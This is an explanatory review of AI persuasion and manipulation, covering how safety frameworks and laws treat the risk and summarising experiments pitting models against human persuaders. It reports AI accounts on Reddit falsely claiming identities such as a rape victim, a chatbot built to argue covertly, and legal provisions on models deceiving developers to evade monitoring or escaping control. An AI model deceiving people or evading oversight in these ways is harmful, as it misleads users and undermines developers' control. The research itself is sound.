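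By October 2026 Google was giving manipulation more space. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than a dozen pages on harmful manipulation, covering possible attacks, the assessment against the critical level, elicitation, and independent outside testing. However, in the chapter on safeguards, the headings on coverage and on resistance to users' attempts to bypass them deal only with hacking and weapons, not manipulation.

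### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks large enough to affect the whole European market or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Every signatory to its safety chapter must examine four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

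The Code's definition of harmful manipulation is broader than Google's. It covers strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. It therefore includes attempts to manipulate a single minister, or people who never converse with the model. Long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect are particular concerns.

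A signatory has to identify how its model could cause such harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It also defines measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached, and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It reports its reasoning to the European Commission's AI Office. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must reduce it before going ahead. This applies to development as well as release, so the Code could require a signatory to pause training, though the signatory sets the tiers and judges whether the risk is acceptable.

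Google's level looks like an attempt to write such a tier. It appeared two months after the Code, and Google's 2025 framework uses the Code's term "systemic risk" when explaining how the company would review the framework. OpenAI also signed the Code, but its compliance document of May 2026 still had no tiers for manipulation. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity. The Code has probably done more than any company's voluntary decision to bring manipulation back into safety testing.

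Article 5 of the AI Act instead bans certain practices and sets no limit on what a model can do. Since February 2025, nobody in the EU may sell or use an AI system that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban also covers systems that exploit someone's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It would apply to a chatbot that frightened a confused pensioner into buying worthless insurance, even if it were far less persuasive than a human salesman. Article 5 would allow a model that could manipulate almost anyone, as long as nobody sold or used it for that purpose.

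The ban also covers manipulative techniques that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their objective. This avoids some of the philosophical difficulty of saying whether a machine intends to manipulate. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that EU rules define the problem mainly by its harmful results. They want developers to count manipulative tactics as well, partly because developers can observe those before release, before anyone has been harmed.

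### California and New York

California's SB 53, which came into force in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property losses, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
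- The model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

Persuasion is not on the list, and a campaign to swing an election would not qualify even if it succeeded. Fraud might, because the law counts theft by false pretences. But the model would have to act without meaningful human oversight, so a fraud that a person closely directed would fall outside the definition. Lawyers could also dispute whether half a million separate frauds of $2,000 each count as a single incident.

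The law comes closer to covering the misalignment route. A model that talked an engineer into releasing it could count as escaping control if deaths or losses on the required scale might follow. Developers must also report certain incidents in which a model deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Both cases depend on what the model does to its developer. A high score on a persuasion test would not by itself require the developer to report it, let alone stop training.

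New York's RAISE Act was originally worded more broadly. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 covered weapons and any conduct by an AI, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person committed it. That could have included many kinds of fraud, but only if they caused at least $1 billion in damage or killed or seriously injured at least 100 people. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law, so California's list is now the better guide to what the act covers. Neither state treats the ability to persuade people as a catastrophic risk in itself.

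### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published a framework under which a model's persuasion capability could trigger a halt. The framework sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are suitable for routine use, those past a "yellow line" need stronger safeguards and controlled release, and those past a "red line" should have their development, deployment or both suspended. The laboratory tested seven areas: persuasion and manipulation, hacking, biological and chemical risks, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

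The laboratory set the yellow line for persuasion at a score of 0.4. Most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. A warning that most models set off is of little use for deciding which of them deserve special caution. A few months later, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached even its alert threshold for manipulation. The two results are compatible because the Shanghai line marks a score on a persuasion test, while Google's level depends on severe harm in the world.

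No model crossed the red line in any area. For persuasion this is weak evidence of safety, since the researchers acknowledged that their tests could not assess the red line. An update in February 2026 tested how well newer models persuade other AI models, which is cheaper than recruiting people but further from the harm in question. Like OpenAI's 2023 rules, the framework therefore describes a level of persuasion that should stop development, but not a test that could show when a model has reached it.

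## AI against human persuaders in controlled experiments, 2025 and 2026

In the spring of 2025, while OpenAI was removing persuasion from its framework, academic researchers were starting to test language models against human persuaders who were paid more if they succeeded. Human persuaders in earlier comparisons had typically earned the same whether or not they changed anyone's mind, so they may not have tried very hard, and a model that beat them may have looked more persuasive than it was.

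### Paid persuaders and a personalised debate

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an online quiz in which 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions. Some worked alone, some chatted with another participant, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for on each question, and about half the time it was the wrong one. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money when the quiz taker picked the answer they were arguing for.

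Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. Claude's lead was about 10 points when it argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when it argued for right ones. These rates overstate the influence of both persuaders, because some people would have chosen the same answer anyway. People working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Human persuaders arguing for wrong answers raised that to about 38%, and Claude raised it to about 45%.

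Claude also began the quiz about 13 points ahead, but its lead shrank by roughly a point with each question while the human persuaders held steady. Most of the decline came on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, the rate at which they followed Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Human persuaders did not lose quiz takers' trust in this way. An experiment with only one conversation may therefore overstate how persuasive a dishonest AI would be to people who meet it repeatedly and can sometimes tell that it is wrong.

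Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between it and people, although DeepSeek was better at arguing for wrong answers. Because they compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment, the evidence is weaker than a randomised contest would provide. The paper was first titled "Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders". The later title, which begins with "When", fits the results better.

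*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they have personal information about their opponent. In the experiment, 900 people debated American political and social questions for about ten minutes, either with each other or with OpenAI's GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants argued for an assigned side, so many were defending a position while their opponent attacked it.

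When GPT-4 had personal information about the person it was debating, the odds that the person would agree with it more afterwards were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who had no such information. An 81.2% increase over even odds gives 1.812 to 1, so GPT-4 was more persuasive in 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%, of the pairs in which their results differed. Without personal information, GPT-4 raised the odds by an estimated 21.9%, but the confidence interval ran from −16.2% to +77.3%, so it might have been more or less persuasive than people.

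The original paper also reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported a calculation error. The corrected p-value (the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the information had no effect) was 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual cut-off of 0.05. GPT-4 with personal information still beat people, but the experiment can't show that the information was the reason.

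The researchers also told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of these debates, while its human opponents wrote more. Later experiments suggest that this handicap mattered a good deal.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, May 2025) found that neither messages tailored to the reader nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. It was still uncertain whether a chatbot was more persuasive than a well-written leaflet.

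### What makes a model more persuasive

A much larger set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in July 2025 and was published in *Science* that December. The experiments tested which features of a model, its training and its instructions make it more persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 responses from British adults. They included no human persuaders, so the results can't show whether AI is more persuasive than people.

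GPT-4o moved people 2.9 points further in a conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.6 points further. The table shows the gains from other changes the researchers made, along with the starting effects, so that readers can see each gain's relative size. Most of the starting effects come from the manuscript by Hackenburg and colleagues that *Science* accepted.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect | Starting effect |
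|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 points | 10.6 points |
| Newer post-training by the developer (GPT-4o, March 2025 against August 2024) | 3.5 points | 8.6 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, open models | 2.3 points | 7.3 points |
| Picking the most persuasive of several replies, companies' own models | 0.6 points | 9.8 points |
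| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points | 8.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 points | 8.5 points |

Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. A model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the leading models would be an estimated 3.2 points more persuasive. The two versions of GPT-4o, which the researchers assumed were the same size, differed by slightly more than that. A developer can therefore make a model considerably more persuasive by changing its post-training, perhaps unintentionally.

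The researchers also trained models to persuade. In the method that worked, the model drafts at least 12 replies at every turn and sends the one that a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, predicts will change the person's mind most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models of this size can run on a laptop, so a rule that covers only the largest models would miss some persuasive ones. Training the models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no detectable effect on persuasion.

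Among eight sets of instructions, the one telling the model to present facts and evidence worked best. Some techniques that psychologists and campaigners favour did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. These included moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and shared experience.

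Personal information added less than a point to the models' persuasive effect, however the researchers used it. Some models had the person's opinion, their reasons for it and nine facts about their background and politics. The small effect is strong evidence against the idea that AI persuades mainly by matching its arguments to a listener's profile. It doesn't rule out larger effects for a system that has read someone's private messages for years.

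### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used AI to check 466,769 claims that the models had made. On a sample of these claims, its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. The models' claims were accurate 81% of the time, but several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under other instructions. It was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the less persuasive August version.

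David Rand, a senior author of the study, suspects that a chatbot pushed to produce more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making them up (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). In one experiment that supports this, the researchers told a model to use made-up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The false claims therefore look like a by-product of the effort to say more rather than the reason the models were persuasive.

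The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who were initially opposed. Such an AI would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate.

### Voters, and an average of earlier studies

On the same day in December 2025, *Nature* published a study by Lin and colleagues in which chatbots argued for candidates in real elections. Two months before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot supporting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Waldron reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about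 10 points. Americans had probably already heard a lot about both candidates, which may explain part of the difference.

The 3.9-point effect was about four times that of political advertisements that other researchers had tested in 2016 and 2020. But an advertisement takes much less of a voter's time than a conversation, and no human in the study tried to persuade the same voters. The result therefore shows that a chatbot can be a powerful campaign tool, but not that it is better than a volunteer who has the same conversation. Participants' opinions moved even though they knew, as Nature Asia points out, that the AI would try to persuade them.

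Much of the persuasive effect again came from the use of facts. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. Most of their claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones, even though the researchers had told the chatbots to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, add that about a third of the effect remained after a month.

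Another December paper, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), seemed to point the other way. It combined seven studies that compared AI directly with people and found almost no difference in persuasiveness. The estimated gap was a Hedges' g of 0.02 in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, AI's lead is half a point, and the interval runs from about 1 point behind to 2 points ahead.

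The results behind the average varied a good deal, and about three-quarters of that variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Of the 12 comparisons in the seven studies, seven used a single fixed message instead of a conversation. Five used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old. In two, participants rated how effective a message seemed, which doesn't measure whether it changed their minds. After accounting for both the model and the topic, the researchers found that AI did better relative to humans in conversations than with fixed messages, but they warned that 12 comparisons were too few for such a detailed analysis.

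Hölbling and colleagues ended their literature search on 22 May 2025, so they had the first version of the quiz experiment and the debates with GPT-4, but no experiments with models from late 2025 or 2026. Their finding of rough parity between AI and human persuaders fairly summarizes the early evidence, but it is a poor guide to how persuasive a recent model can be in a long conversation.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

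The strongest evidence comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. Their paper, published in June 2026 and revised in November, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On political questions, each followed the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which was to use information.

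The human experts had financial incentives and time to prepare. They could win £1,000 cash prizes, choose their issues and research them beforehand. Before the first experiment, each debater also held about five practice conversations with real participants. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising company and earned £140 an hour. They had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, and they received the issues a week in advance.

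| Human persuaders | Number | AI's lead in persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 8.2 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 5.9 points |

These figures come from a statistical model that pools the first three experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues also report a gap of 6.0 points for the debaters, from a version of the model that compares them only with the AI conversations in the debaters' own experiment. The 4.6-point gap is comparable with those for the other groups in the table, while the 6.0-point gap is comparable with the coaching results, which the researchers measured in the same way. AI was clearly ahead on either figure.

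In the first two experiments, AI moved people by an average of 13.9 points. Of the people who began by opposing the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. More than half of the opponents still did not support it after talking to AI, even though most of them could have done so without personal sacrifice. AI was superhuman in the sense that it beat experts on average, but it was still very far from being able to persuade almost everyone.

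Hackenburg and colleagues also found no individual human who was more persuasive than AI. They estimated that persuaders within each group differed little in skill, which is good evidence that few experts were far more persuasive than the experts' average. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because the debaters held only about 18 conversations each. If individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on one debater's average is about 7 points either way. The study might therefore not have been able to identify a rare person who could match AI.

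The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but many could probably have guessed, since the AI answered almost instantly and at length. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so guessing correctly may have made little difference.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

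Before the second experiment, 43 debaters received coaching. A software tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. They finished 4.1 points behind the AI, compared with 6.0 points before. The coaching may have helped, but the two figures come from separate experiments and the debaters had also gained experience in the meantime.

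In the same experiment, the researchers tested an AI that had to write at human speed and length. Normally the models sent about 294 words in less than a second. The debaters in the first experiment had averaged 54 words after a wait of 95 seconds. Delaying the AI's replies was easy, but the models were bad at keeping to a word limit, so the researchers corrected the limit every day. If *E* is the length they wanted on average, *M* is the average so far and *p* is the share of the conversations already collected, the next target is

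(*E* − *pM*) / (1 − *p*).

If the intended average was 51 words and the average halfway through was 61, the next target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5 = 41 words. The final average would then be 51 if the model met that target. The restricted AI ended up averaging 55 words and waited 92 seconds.

The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI, about level with the coached debaters, who were 4.1 points behind. This suggests that the models don't have a subtler understanding of people than a champion debater does, or at least that they don't need one to be more persuasive, since they write five times as much and do it immediately. A campaign would have no reason to slow a model down, though, so the result explains AI's lead without making AI any less useful to a campaign.

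### Many claims, true or false

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI is more persuasive than humans because it can fit more checkable claims into a conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 such claims and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI was not significantly more persuasive than humans. Among the humans, too, the more persuasive groups made more claims.

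Participants' ratings are consistent with this. When the researchers restricted the AI, people rated its arguments about 12 points weaker and said they had learned less, by a similar amount. Ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell about half as far, and people found the slower AI more human.

This falls short of proof because the restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims all at once, and any of the three could have made the difference. For example, an argument that arrives in a long burst may leave people less time to think of objections. Groups also differ in many ways besides their claims, and 13 group averages can show a close correlation that individual conversations do not. Hackenburg and colleagues did find that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words, but they can't say why. Each claim might add a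 little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given listener, or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

Liu and colleagues instead attributed their quiz result to confident wording. They found that Claude used more words of total conviction, such as "completely" and "totally", and that people were more likely to follow persuaders who used them. In the 2026 experiments, AI used such words less often than the humans did and was still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a quick quiz, but it can't explain the later result.

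The human persuaders don't seem to have chosen the wrong approach either. In 71% of their conversations, they said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. Those conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-based ones.

The number of *accurate* claims explained 75% of the variation in persuasion, compared with 89% for the number of all claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up, and false claims were as closely associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. In the quiz, people did notice when Claude was wrong and trusted it less afterwards. Someone who already knows the answer to a trivia question can use it to spot a false claim, but someone reading 37 statements about housing policy has no such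 answer to check them against.

If listeners can't filter out false claims, the accuracy of AI persuasion depends mostly on the people who build and deploy the models. In the 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. Two equally persuasive models may therefore do very different amounts of harm.

### Raising real money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because participants can change a rating without giving anything up. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a company that had raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to one of 18 canvassers recruited from the company, talked to Claude Opus 4.6, or discussed a neutral subject with an AI. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

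Earlier research had shown that information-heavy conversations can change opinions with little effect on political action. The researchers therefore told Claude to focus on concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the neutral conversation, Claude raised the average gift by 21.3p and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, hence the paper's claim of "more than 3x". The 14.7p difference is fairly precise (confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p), but the ratio is much less so, because the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

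The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more. Participants also rated Claude above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how the conversation had affected them, including emotional ones. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who feel convinced may rate everything highly.

The canvassers were well paid and had an unusually suitable cause, which makes the AI's win over them more impressive. But they had to type to strangers, so they could not use any skills that depend on a voice or a face. The participants were also giving away money they had only just received, to a well-known charity, so the experiment does not show that AI can persuade people to give away their savings.

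### What remained after five to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. In the three opinion experiments, 2,782 people rated the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect immediately afterwards | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% confidence interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 points |
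| Humans | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 points |

About a seventh of AI's effect had lasted. The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero, and AI's lead over human persuaders had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). Neither effect was detectable in donations. When people received another £1 about four and a half months later, any increase in giving among those who had talked to Claude was within what chance would explain.

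AI kept at least as large a share of its initial effect on opinions over time as human persuaders did, even though it presented facts more quickly. Because some of the effect lasted, it is also less likely that participants had simply told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear.

The 2025 experiments on British political issues found that more of the effect remained after a shorter time, with 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect left after one month. If opinions kept fading at that rate, almost nothing would remain after ten months (0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001). Most of the loss apparently comes early, and a small part of the change lasts much longer. The comparison is rough because the models and participants were different, and the researchers had not preregistered the 2026 follow-up. A conversation in the last week of a campaign would influence a vote much more than one held the previous winter.

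These figures measure the effect of a single conversation. People can talk to a chatbot every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, add to it or tire people. The quiz gives some reason to expect people to resist, at least when they have caught the persuader being wrong.

### The limits of the contest

Hackenburg and colleagues' conclusion covers only text and the people they tested. Experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than debaters and canvassers. People might also be more persuasive face to face, where their standing and sympathy count for more. The evidence for a face-to-face advantage is mixed. The researchers cite recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and adding attentive, non-judgemental listening to a video conversation made no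 difference.

The rules of the chat may have slowed the humans down. The researchers didn't allow copying and pasting, to make sure no participant used AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner with a file of prepared answers could send much more in the same time. This matters because AI's lead seems to come from the volume it sends.

The persuaders were also all strangers. People often change their minds because of a friend, a doctor or someone else they trust, and AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people like these. The experiments did not involve high stakes either. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest testing actual votes, large or regular donations, and compliance with public-health advice.

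The participants had volunteered for online surveys, and many took part several times. AI's lead held in participants' first sessions and in 45 of the 49 subgroups examined, so it doesn't depend on a few unusual people. But all the participants were paid, and the researchers acknowledge that such long conversations would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

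## Does the laboratory result hold in the world?

Outside a paid experiment, a campaign that wants a chatbot to argue for a housing policy must either get people to agree to the conversation or slip the argument into something they are already doing. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's opinions during ordinary use without telling them it is trying to.

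### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot built to secretly argue against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, then had a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy, and would be about 0.9 and 9 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. The open conversation therefore worked about as well as those in earlier laboratory experiments, so a weak model probably doesn't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion.

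If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of a difference between two groups was roughly √(2/1053) = 0.044 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for hidden persuasion would run from about −0.05 to 0.12, or be somewhat narrower if the researchers adjusted for people's earlier answers. The true effect could be zero, and even the top of that range is a third of the effect of the open conversation.

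Part of the gap is probably because the hidden persuader had fewer opportunities to persuade. The open conversation was entirely about economic policy, but the hidden persuader had to wait for the topic to come up, and someone who mostly wants recipes and help with spreadsheets may hardly mention it in eight weeks.

A chatbot that hides its purpose also has to limit how much it argues. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI seemed to be persuasive because it made dozens of factual claims, which would look odd in an answer about mortgages. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It reports that explicitly telling a model to argue for one side sharply increased its effect on people's positions, while an informative conversation had no detectable effect.

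Timing may also have affected the result. The open conversation came after the weeks of ordinary use, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old by the end and had time to fade. People who have just heard an open appeal may also guess which answer the researchers want.

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Kalla, one of those colleagues, had no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. He had co-written Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

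Their conclusion is convincing for a chatbot that tries to change voters' minds on one familiar issue. But the experiment covered only one policy, and the chatbot always argued against what the user already thought. It may be easier to strengthen an opinion that someone already leans towards, or to shape one on a subject they have never considered. A chatbot could also bring up the subject unprompted, though this would make it more likely to be discovered, or push the same ideology across hundreds of subjects.

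Even a one-point effect could matter in a close election, but less than it first appears, because a propagandist would push everyone in the same direction and could only convert people who disagreed. If half of 100 million users disagreed and 1% of those switched sides, the propagandist would gain 500,000 supporters, or half a point overall. The evidence for this effect is also the most relevant to Altman's fear that a system could slightly nudge a vast number of people, and it suggests the nudge would be small on any one issue.

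### The covert experiment on Reddit

An earlier field experiment seemed to show the opposite. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum on which OpenAI based its test of the same name. Unlike OpenAI, they posted their AI's replies in live discussions, where the original posters could award them deltas.

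In the system described in the withdrawn write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), one model filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The researchers randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three methods, and the system wrote 16 possible replies. Another model compared the replies in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes.

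| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Rank among individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that also had the poster's inferred age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% | 13–25% | 99th percentile |
| AI that had only the post | 17% | 12–23% | 98th percentile |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had won deltas | 9% | 5–14% | 88th percentile |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% | – |

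The researchers wrote that the best result was approaching thresholds "that experts associate with the emergence of existential AI risks". That reads far too much into a success rate on a forum whose members post because they want to hear objections. A delta can also mean that someone has reconsidered only part of a view, and the researchers did not check later whether the change lasted.

The comparison with humans is weak as well. The AI accounts posted only the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure included every direct reply, even careless ones, and the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. They also commented on 1,061 posts but counted only the 478 that were not later deleted. If posters who disliked the AI's replies were more likely to delete their posts, excluding those posts would have inflated the AI's success rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used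 AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a cruder total of 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which is still more than twice the human rate.

Much of the AI's success may have come from lying. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the forum's moderators release them. In 43% of them, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. An honest person could make such claims only if they were true. The released comments don't show which method produced each one, so outsiders can't calculate how much these false claims contributed to the AI's success.

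The comparisons between AI methods are more reliable because the researchers did randomise those. Personal information added only one point, and training on successful replies seems to have made the AI less persuasive. Both results resemble what Hackenburg and colleagues found in the laboratory.

The experiment had serious ethical failures. The researchers did not ask the forum's users for consent and broke its rule against undisclosed AI comments. They also falsely told the models, in their instructions, that users had given informed consent. They contacted the moderators only after collecting the data. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules, and said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), called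 the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not binding. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning, although it judged the harm minor and did not oppose publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

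The result is useful evidence that AI arguments can persuade people who aren't being paid and don't know they're being studied, but it can't support a claim that AI is several times more persuasive than humans. It is also compatible with the eight-week experiment, because the people on ChangeMyView had asked for an argument, unlike the chatbot's users.

### Influence operations

Governments don't need anyone's consent to run covert propaganda. In its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, OpenAI said it had banned accounts linked to one Russian and one Iranian operation.

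The Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake institute, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the institute employed local researchers who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and that these researchers produced much of what it published. The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them.

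The operators of an influence operation used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. The rating describes how far an operation's material spreads, not how many people believe it. The operators' claims of success also deserve some suspicion, since people reporting to a boss have a reason to exaggerate.

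The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports. The operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles and pitch them to real publications. They also posted AI-written comments on social media, but these seem to have attracted little attention. The articles had the advantage of appearing in outlets that already had readers.

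In both cases, AI let an operator quickly produce a fluent article or convincing forgery that used to require a skilled writer who knew the language. But neither case shows that AI-written text is unusually good at changing minds. The Russian operation relied on real employees and a respectable front, and a human forger could have written the documents. A government might reasonably worry about propaganda that is so easy to produce, but it would learn little about that danger from a contest between a chatbot and champion debaters.

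### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns had a strong incentive to use persuasive AI in the November 2026 elections. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) collected the early evidence and concluded that AI had made little difference. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet they lost badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards the party that used it.

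That counts against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a modest one. Many things besides advertising decide an election, and polls can miss by several points for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Any voters the advertisements won over early would already have shown up in the polls. The advertisements are also a poor test of AI's persuasive skill, because a campaign can use AI to make a video while its human staff choose the message.

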